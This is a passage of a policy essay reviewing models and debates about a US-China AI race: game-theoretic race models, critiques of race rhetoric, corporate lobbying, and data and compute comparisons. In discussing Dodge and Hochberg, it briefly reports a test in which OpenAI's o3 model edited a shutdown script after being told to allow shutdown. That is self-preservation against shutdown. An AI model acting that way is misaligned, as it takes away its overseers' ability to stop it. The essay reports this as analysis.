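Dafoe also sketched four kinds of international body. The weakest would only set safety standards. A second would also inspect countries and authorise sanctions, and a third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would own the dangerous technology, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Dafoe doubted that great powers would easily give up so much control, and he wanted safeguards to keep such a body from becoming a tyranny. He thought the standards agency was almost certainly worth pursuing.

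Dafoe mentioned China only a few times. He noted American and European complaints that China was extracting technology from foreign companies, and asked how much it gained from its large economy, its citizens' data and its ability to shut out competitors. In a footnote, he called AlphaGo the closest thing so far to a Sputnik moment, though mostly for East Asians. China matters most in his condition about trust, where he wrote that China and the West had a relatively cooperative relationship by the standards of arms races. That judgement did not hold up well, and after Washington restricted chip sales in October 2022, an agreement looked harder to reach by his own criteria.

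### Are close races more dangerous?

Dafoe later helped to answer his own question in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models two states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind may catch up over time. In this model, the effect of a smaller gap on safety depends on how hostile the states are and how far behind the weaker one is. In the public version of the 2013 model, by contrast, a smaller gap always means less safety until the two teams are level.

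If the states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one has little hope of winning, the weaker state avoids cutting corners unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But a very hostile state that is behind and still within reach of the leader will cut corners, because taking risks gives it the best chance of winning. In that case, the danger falls if it catches up. US export controls that slow China without taking it out of the contest could leave it behind but still within reach, and so more likely to cut corners if it is very hostile, although the model can't be used to determine whether they have.

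Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can backfire. A state that held back because the riskiest version was too dangerous may go ahead once that version becomes somewhat safer, and the risk it then takes can cancel out the improvement. Safety research is therefore not always enough if the pressure to race stays the same.

### Should rivals know how strong the other side is?

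In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state's chance of winning rises with its lead in score, at a rate called decisiveness, m. At m = 0, both states are equally likely to win, whatever their scores. Dropping all its precautions would raise a state's score by 1. At m = 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

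When the model includes luck, public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In the plotted example, private information becomes safer once decisiveness (m) passes about 6. Knowing a rival's strength makes states compete less if they are far apart, but makes them cut their precautions drastically if they are level. When luck matters a lot, cutting precautions gains little, so level states cut them much less.

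So the earlier warning about openness applies mainly to races in which a small lead decides the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested that decisiveness is low while the route to a technology is unclear and high once engineers know what to build. In 2013 nobody knew how to build AGI. If companies now believe that more compute reliably produces better systems, the case for secrecy is stronger than it was then. Like the earlier work, theirs found that states that don't know even their own strength are never less safe than states that do.

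They used the example of American and Soviet missiles to illustrate the harm secrecy can do. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about his factories' output. The United States rushed to build missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States was racing against a lead that did not exist, but its leaders were choosing how many missiles to build, which is not quite the choice in the model.

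### When do rules against unsafe work help?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single choice with a race of many rounds, in which teams earn something along the way as well as a final prize. Unsafe teams move s times as fast as safe ones (s here measures speed, not safety) but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. The probability of this setback is p for a team that is always unsafe. Teams copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

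When the prize is large and near, there are three possible situations.

| Risk of a setback | With unsafe work 1.5 times as fast | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| p above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Teams choose safety without being told to |
| p between the two limits | 33% to 78% | All would gain if everyone were safe, but teams choose to be unsafe |
| p below 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Teams are unsafe and better off for it |

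The lower limit comes from comparing a world where every team is unsafe with one where every team is safe. In the unsafe world, teams finish s times as fast but keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so average winnings are higher there when s(1 − p) is more than 1. The upper limit is higher because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which tempts teams to be unsafe even when they would all be better off safe.

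Han and colleagues concluded that regulation is useful only when the risk is intermediate. It changes nothing at higher risk and holds back useful work at lower risk. If the prize is very far off, earnings along the way matter more and careful teams usually do well, though teams may even be too cautious.

The advice for low-risk races depends on the model's assumption that a setback can do no worse than wipe out what developers have earned. The researchers got the same results when a setback also hit the other racers, but they measured welfare only by the racers' payoffs. If a disaster killed people who had no part in the race, a 30 per cent risk would hardly justify leaving developers alone. The model fits ordinary product failures much better than the catastrophes Dafoe had in mind.

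### Do more competitors make it worse?

Researchers disagree about the 2013 finding that extra teams usually add danger. In Polborn's (2025) model, adding a second competitor creates the danger, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. The model's most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last, though all players end up choosing the same level.

A year later the same economist co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If an industry with a fixed total of resources splits into more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of doom when AGI arrives goes up. On this view, merging companies could make the race safer, as Armstrong and colleagues had suggested.

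Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for the firm that gets there. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This may be why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while they continue to build it. A firm in this position can sincerely want rules that bind everyone and still refuse to slow down alone.

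The effect of restricting compute also depends on the number of competitors. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. UChicago Harris reported that with few competitors it may also make AGI safer, because firms have enough to spend on both speed and safety. With many competitors, the effect on safety reverses. Two careful models give different results on how the number of competitors affects safety, so basing policy on the simple rule that fewer teams are safer would be unwise.

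### Can rivals agree to slow down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if every competitor did the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, asked what stops them from slowing down. In their model, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and every advance carries some risk of ending both firms' profits forever.

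If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race ends at a predictable point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. The result is still not safe, because competition may push both firms further than a monopolist would go. But if news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival stopping in time, and both may race until disaster is certain.

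Trust matters as well as visibility. In a simplified version of the model, each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

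This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises the danger, because the two concern different information. A team that knows how strong its rival is may decide that it must take risks to win, but it no longer has to once it knows that the rival has stopped. An inspection system could in principle provide only the useful kind of information by confirming a pause while revealing little about each side's abilities, though it would be hard to design.

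In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published that month, models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, risk arises only when the most advanced system gets ahead of safety research.

Firms give up some profit growth if they develop AI no faster than safety research advances. Suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If the firms start level with safety research, they would do better to hold back together only if racing carried a risk equivalent to more than 5 per cent a year. Racing is the stable outcome when the risk is low, and it stops being stable when the risk is high enough. In between, the firms may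 settle into racing or holding back, and what each expects the other to do can decide which. Holding back is harder if each firm can hide its latest systems for a while, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms but thought their results might also apply to the United States and China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, wrote about states directly. Each state either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, or pauses. They let a catastrophe cost a state more than winning would gain it, and found four possible situations:

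- Both states pause, because racing is too dangerous whatever the other does.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is likeliest when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- The leader pauses and the weaker state races, hoping to overtake it.

In the third situation, diplomacy can help without changing what either government wants. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the 15 per cent figure is the researchers' own estimate from surveys of AI researchers. Their central idea was already partly present in the 2013 model, where a team that fears catastrophe far more than defeat has low enmity, and low enmity makes teams careful. They add a yes-or-no choice, which is closer to how governments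 decide on a ban and allows two governments to be stuck in a race that neither wants.

A leader could also offer its rival an incentive to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact, named after the nuclear agency, in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. It would conflict with American policy, which since 2022 has been to share less.

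### Do people cut corners when they race?

All these conclusions are deductions about what rational players would do. The historical case researchers cite most often is the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some still worried until the first test in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly blame uncertainty about Germany's progress for the decision to press ahead.

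Fear of a German bomb explains why the Manhattan Project began. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. That fear explains much less of the decision to go ahead with the Trinity test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. The physicists had also stopped to calculate whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The case is better evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can start a dangerous project. Han likewise wrote, in later work on rewards and punishments, that people who believe in an AI race may cut corners whether or not the race is real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had based their criticism of race rhetoric on a similar worry.

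There is little experimental evidence, and it is recent. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 people to play a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

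The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. People's general appetite for risk didn't predict how they played either. The opponent's last choice had the strongest influence. If it was unsafe, the odds that a person would choose the unsafe option next nearly doubled.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the researchers looked for it only after their original predictions had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings. The experiment supports the idea that one competitor's recklessness makes others more reckless, which Armstrong and colleagues had described as teams lowering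 their precautions a little at a time in response to each other. It is much weaker evidence of how a government or a large company would behave if a mistake could harm everyone.

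## The critics' case that the race story is wrong and harmful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed a race and asked how dangerous it would be. Other critics object to the story that the United States and China are racing at all. They argue that the story misdescribes AI, that it does harm when people believe it, even if it is false, and that people spread it because it suits their interests or prejudices. Evidence for one charge is often poor evidence for another. For example, the fact that a company profits from the story doesn't show that the story is false, and harm from the story doesn't show that the officials who believe it are dishonest.

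### Many contests, and the danger of rushing

Michael Horowitz had compared AI to electricity, and in Foreign Policy's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) he drew on that comparison to predict many AI arms races at once rather than a face-off between two countries. He expected governments and some violent groups to write algorithms for particular tasks or adapt commercial ones, and he thought Canada, France and Singapore could also make great strides. He reasoned that AI is software, unlike battleships and nuclear weapons, and that companies were paying for most of it. Private investors put $15 billion to $23 billion into AI in North America in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on its unclassified AI programmes.

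If he was right, "Who is ahead in AI?" has no single answer. His point about software is weaker now that the largest models need so many advanced chips, which he had said might happen.

People can also accept Horowitz's description and still want to race. One example is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper by Dodge and Hochberg (2026) for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. Like Horowitz, they call AI a general-purpose capability, and they say it is an error to treat it as a class of weapons. They conclude that the United States should compete harder for chips, factories, electricity and engineers. Horowitz's objection is a good argument against picturing the rivalry as a single track with a finish line, but it doesn't show that the rivalry is mild.

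Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, argued in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems, and that this, rather than falling behind, was the real danger for each country. An army with unreliable targeting software may kill its own soldiers or start a fight it did not want, even if it fielded the software first.

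Scharre overstated his case by setting the danger of a country's own faulty systems against the danger of an enemy's better ones. Both can hurt a country, which is why the US commission wanted both speed and testing. But he was right to give testing priority, because a government controls how well it tests its own systems far more than it controls how fast its rival advances.

In 2019 Scharre also told readers not to fear a robot uprising. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes that danger seriously. It lists three risks of racing: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of machines far more intelligent than they are. If the third risk is real, Scharre's argument is stronger than he presented it, because a rushed system endangers everyone.

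### How a false belief in a race can come true

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. A real race may tempt developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and may make conflict more likely. The narrative can do damage even if nobody is racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their paper, describes how people who think they are in a fierce competition come to see ethical questions as impediments and drop them. Chatham House (2023) pointed to a less obvious change, in which governments keep their ethical principles but value them mainly as a way to get ahead.

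Talk of a race can also start one. Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China is rushing to build AGI. They spend more on AI, relax safety rules and stop selling China chips. Chinese officials reasonably conclude from the spending and the chip ban that Washington wants to dominate them. Advisers in Beijing who had recommended caution lose the argument, and China starts a crash programme. The Americans find out and feel vindicated, even though their belief was false when they acted on it. All of this can happen without anyone lying or behaving irrationally. The American rush to build missiles in the late 1950s also began with a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead.

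There is some evidence for the critics' claim that American race rhetoric weakens advocates of AI safety inside Beijing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark at one meeting, but it is the kind of evidence that would support the claim.

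*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 publications. Some scholars argue that China's central government presents AI as a matter of national security to get local officials, companies and the public to act. Presenting an issue this way, known as securitization, makes exceptional measures easier to justify. American and Chinese securitization reinforce each other, but Beijing evidently also has its own uses for such language, even though it officially condemns Washington's "cold war mentality".

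The timeline is evidence against a strong version of the theory, in which race talk reliably produces races. China set its goal of leading the world in AI in July 2017, before most of the American race talk. Nine years later, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urged the United States not to provoke it. If the strong version were right, the talk should have produced this race by now. China's clearest reaction has been in chips, where Washington's 2022 export controls gave Beijing another reason to build an industry it already wanted. Beijing was reacting to what Washington did, which matters more to a rival than what American executives say.

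*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy, also raises the concern that the race story could be self-fulfilling. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the collection argues that the story's power depends less on its accuracy than on how it narrows the choices politicians consider. That is plausible, but it makes the idea of a self-fulfilling race hard to refute. A critic can say that a race proves the prophecy came true, and that the absence of one proves the story was false. To avoid this, critics need to say in advance what they expect Beijing to do, and by when.

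### Companies that gain from the story

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that wants tighter regulation of technology companies, has kept a timeline of American race rhetoric. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes how a sporadic talking point became an institutional position, with government bodies, companies and military officials working together. One of its examples is the commission's re-establishment as a private organisation under the same chairman. The institute found that companies and their allies cited the race to argue against antitrust law and privacy rules and for public funding of AI.

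Some of the critics' evidence is hard to dismiss. In April 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Facebook's handling of user data, a photographer captured his private notes. They included an answer to use if a senator proposed breaking up the company, which was that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper warning that several antitrust bills could harm national security. Twelve former senior officials then signed a letter making similar points. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

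The institute also disputed the lobbyists' implication that Chinese companies faced no such restrictions. It pointed out that Beijing was taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent and had a growing body of data protection law, though it did not claim that China enforced that law well.

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, looks more broadly at how technology companies used the China race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. In the companion article for Transformer, Liu compares what executives said in testimony, advertisements and official submissions with what they wanted from the government, and interviews specialists on China.

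At the 2018 hearings, Zuckerberg also warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as face recognition. Two years earlier he had jogged through Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that America must win "the AI War".

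The most damaging case is from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that Anthropic and Google also appealed to international competition in their submissions.

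These examples show that companies used the story often and for many purposes. They cannot show how often companies lobbied without it, because the researchers were looking for cases in which companies used it.

The companies also drew opposite conclusions from the race. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but also saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Nvidia went further and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and the chipmakers want to sell to them. Their disagreement shows that the race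 story alone does not determine policy. Liu accepts that some advocates of the race story are sincere.

Transformer discloses a funding connection behind Liu's article. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation has also funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, two of the bodies that Liu describes as shaping President Biden's China policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Any bias would probably make the article less critical of those bodies than of Nvidia or the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. But Liu does name them and describe their influence, and readers can check most of the quotations.

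### Did the talk change policy?

To show that rhetoric caused a policy, a researcher has to show that officials would have decided differently without it, and the published cases fall well short of showing that. The best evidence would be memos or drafts in which an official changes position after hearing the race argument. Researchers could also compare similar bills where lobbyists used the argument against only one, or check whether policy follows the volume of race talk more closely than it follows China's actions. Another option is an experiment that gives legislators' staff the same bill with and without a paragraph about China.

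| Decision | How people used the race | What weakens the link |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust bills in Congress, 2021–2022 | Lobbyists said the bills would help foreign rivals | The bills failed, but companies had many other arguments against them |
| California's AI safety bill SB 1047, 2024 | A website that Andreessen Horowitz funded said it would "let China take the lead on AI" | The governor vetoed it, mainly on the ground that it singled out the largest models whatever their use |
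| Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | His adviser David Sacks said the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 proved him right | Trump's party had promised the repeal in 2024, and he signed it on the day R1 came out |

Trump had already made the decision when Sacks defended it, so the Chinese model almost certainly did not cause it. The argument has also sometimes failed, as when Biden's July 2021 order on competition explicitly rejected the idea that America should tolerate monopolies at home to face foreign ones.

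*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, offers better evidence. It reports that industry witnesses first tied the unfettered development of AI to American values, and that a number of senators then took up the connection. That order is what one would expect if the witnesses influenced the senators. But the commission had been telling Congress about a contest with China since 2021, so the witnesses may have been repeating what senators already believed.

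Belief in a race probably had its largest effect on the export controls. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the China analyst Paul Triolo describes how a general concern about misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a concern about China in particular. Officials came to fear that China would gain a strategic advantage if it reached AGI first, and decided to slow it down. Chip companies had good reason to oppose the controls, and some of the officials behind them came from research groups with no product to sell. The controls are therefore good evidence that belief in a race changed policy, but weak evidence that corporate lobbying did. Critics who focus on lobbyists may overlook people who acted on the race story because they believed it.

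### McInerney on old fears of Asia

In 2024 Kerry McInerney, a researcher who studies AI and race, argued that the American story of an AI arms race revives older fears of Asia. Her claim, as He and Heeks summarise it, is that the story presents China as a racial and civilisational threat. Her examples include an American general who said in 2023 that his society was Judeo-Christian and had a moral compass, and that "not everybody does". Another is a journalist who traced China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucius and to a docile public. Talk like this makes the contest seem to arise from what Chinese people are, and so seem impossible to end by agreement.

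McInerney compares this with the American panic about Japanese industry in the 1980s. In Detroit in 1982, two men who blamed Japanese carmakers for lost jobs beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman. She thinks the Justice Department also confused a government with a people in its China Initiative, which began in 2018 as a campaign against economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 per cent of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

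McInerney accepts that there are good grounds to criticise China's government for repression. Her argument is about how Americans describe the threat. She shows that some people in this debate, including senior officers, use racialized language, but she did not measure how common it is, because she collected articles through news alerts and chose the ones that seemed relevant. She did this work for AI Now's timeline, so her evidence partly overlaps with the institute's. The China Initiative is also weak evidence about AI rhetoric in particular, because it dealt mainly with trade secrets and research grants.

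Her argument should still worry people who want America to win. The commission had pointed out that most Chinese students who earn American PhDs stay in the United States. But scientists of Chinese descent have said that investigations made them afraid, and some have considered leaving. If the United States frightens them away, it loses researchers it needs to compete.

### What defenders of the story reply

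Defenders of the race story can point out that China's ambitions are real. The State Council published its goal for 2030, and the Chinese military is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Dodge and Hochberg add a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-backed group used Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. This is good evidence of hostile intent, but the spies relied on an American model, so it isn't evidence of a Chinese lead. It also doesn't show that Beijing is racing to build AGI.

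A claim can also be both self-serving and true. Amodei's warnings about Chinese AI may be correct even though chip controls would handicap his competitors. The evidence on lobbying is a reason to check what companies say about China, as Altman's 2017 claim shows, but checking requires evidence about China itself, not just about who benefits. The same applies to AI Now's claims, since it wanted tighter regulation before it studied the race story.

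Dodge and Hochberg's most important argument is that China would cheat on an AI treaty. They expect American courts to enforce the treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party lets its own companies ignore it. They think China favours international rules partly because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also doubt that inspectors could catch violations, because the equipment looks the same whether a model is drafting a legal brief or a fraudulent email. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and a long Soviet record of breaking arms agreements.

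They argue persuasively that inspectors could hardly monitor how people use AI, but their case is weaker for training the largest models, which takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Their own remedy, denying China those chips, also depends on knowing where chips go, so their objection to a treaty applies to an embargo too. They admit that smugglers and cloud services already get around the controls. Their history is also selective. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites, although Washington later accused Russia of breaking the treaty.

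Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing the verification argument, though this does not make the argument wrong. The same section describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model edited a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Yet Dodge and Hochberg recommend going "as quickly as possible" and do not answer Scharre's worry about rushed systems.

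### The talks of September and November 2026

Rivalry did not stop the United States and China from taking steps to cooperate on AI in the autumn of 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite a mid-September newspaper report that quoted Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Axios reported that, after a summit with Xi Jinping that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. In November the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

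Trump did not say what the guardrails were. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements from the talks. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS had predicted that a summit between the two leaders would disappoint the heads of AI laboratories, who wanted coordinated limits on the pace of frontier AI.

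Rivals can evidently talk about AI while each tries to win. A channel for discussing incidents is the easiest kind of cooperation, because it helps both governments even if each expects the other to cheat, and neither has to build less. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found that American and Chinese academics were still working together to a significant extent, as were some companies.

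So the claim that race talk makes cooperation impossible is too strong, though such talk may still make cooperation shallower or harder. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for joint regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reported. The talks also do not refute Dodge and Hochberg's prediction, because the two governments have announced no limit that China could break. A written limit on training or deployment, with a way for each side to check the other's compliance, would test it.

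## Was China about to take the lead, and what decides who leads?

Companies that profited from fear of China may still have been right that it could take the lead in AI. Kai-Fu Lee and the US commission both predicted that China could soon pass the United States, and there is now enough evidence to check their predictions. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began collecting that evidence before either of them published. His report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), came out in March 2018, six months before Lee's book.

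### Ding's index

Ding divided AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he estimated the two countries' shares of the world total, using whatever figures he could find for both. He then averaged each country's four shares.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8% | 46.2% |
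| Data | Mobile phone users | 20% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies; investment in them | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Average | | 17% | 33% |

Ding concluded that China had about half of America's capabilities and was ahead only in data. Some people, including Qi Lu, the chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought data mattered enough to outweigh everything else. To test this, Ding calculated that data would need more than four times the weight of each other driver for the two countries to draw level. By his own figures, the multiple is slightly over five, because China led by 14.5 points on data and trailed by a total of 76.1 points on the other drivers.

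Ding called the index a first cut, and it is crude. A count of phone users leaves out the foreign customers of American companies, and AI experts disagreed about how much each driver mattered. The investment figures were also changing fast. Chinese AI companies raised $2.6 billion between 2012 and 2016, while American ones raised $17.2 billion, but in 2017 Chinese start-ups took 48 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups and American ones 38 per cent. Lee's book appeared in 2018, and the boom in Chinese funding may partly explain his confidence.

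Ding returned to the subject in 2023 with Jenny Xiao and Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board. That May, OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the Senate that one peril of regulating AI was that it might slow American industry and let China get ahead. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Ding, Xiao and Toner argued that China was not poised to surge ahead even if new rules did slow American companies. They wrote that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended heavily on American research and technology, and that Chinese developers already worked under much tighter political, regulatory and economic limits.

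### Data

Lee estimated that a Chinese internet company had roughly ten times as much data as its American equivalent, but extra data usually brings diminishing returns. For example, when a shopping site estimates what share of its customers will click on an advertisement, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of customers it has observed. If the error starts at one percentage point, ten times as much data reduces it to about a third of a point. The next tenfold increase removes only another fifth of a point, which few customers would notice.

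Preston McAfee, an economist who had worked at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, pointed out other weaknesses in Lee's argument in *Review of AI Superpowers*. He agreed that data is decisive in web search, where people keep looking for new things and the company with the most traffic learns about them first. But he doubted that a shortage of data held companies back in tasks such as sorting photographs or answering customers' complaints. Data also loses value at very different speeds. A labelled photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge is nearly as useful after fifty years, but someone who searched for a pickup truck last year has probably bought one by now.

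McAfee's best argument uses Lee's own account of China. Lee had argued that American internet companies failed there because the Chinese market was so unusual. If it is that unusual, McAfee replied, data about Chinese customers will be "next to useless" for selling anything to anyone else. TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, became enormously popular abroad, but it could learn what Americans like from Americans' own viewing. Its success is therefore better evidence of the quality of ByteDance's software than of the value of Chinese data in other markets.

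Large language models then changed which data mattered. They learn mainly by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the public web, and records of mobile payments are of little help with that. *The Sino-American tech race*, an article from the months after OpenAI released GPT-4, listed data, hardware and expertise as China's three shortages. City authorities in Beijing were promising developers 15,880 data sets from 115 state-affiliated organisations.

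The article also noted that GPT-4 did remarkably well in Chinese although OpenAI had trained it on little Chinese text, and that Baidu had trained its ERNIE model on a lot of English. Learning evidently transfers between languages better than McAfee's argument about shoppers would suggest. But this also weakens Lee's case, because an American company can build a model that works well in Chinese without any Chinese customers. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding discussed why data may not be like oil, the comparison behind Lee's description of China as the Saudi Arabia of data. Most data is useful for only a few purposes, whereas the same barrel of oil can run almost any engine.

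### Compute and the example of DeepSeek

Ding had been most pessimistic about China's chips. Four of the ten leading American chip companies specialised in graphics processors (GPUs), the best chips for training AI, but none of the top ten Chinese companies did. He thought China might take a long time to catch up, if it ever did.

Chips turned out to be the scarce input. Researchers can copy an algorithm from a paper and text from the web, but two companies cannot use the same chip at the same time. Once developers found that language models kept improving with more training compute, they all wanted the same advanced chips, which very few factories can make. From October 2022, American export controls made those chips even harder for Chinese companies to get.

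In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI called compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, so a shortage also slows the research that might make up for it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to refute this in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. On some tests it came close to OpenAI's o1, a model of the same type. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that American technology stocks then lost $1 trillion.

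R1 is good evidence that a company can get within months of the leaders with perhaps a tenth of their training compute, but much weaker evidence that compute does not matter. Companies with more compute can adopt an efficient method too, especially if its inventor publishes it, as DeepSeek did, and so regain their tenfold advantage. Followers can also copy what the leaders have shown to be possible, but that takes time. Epoch AI estimates that even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version.

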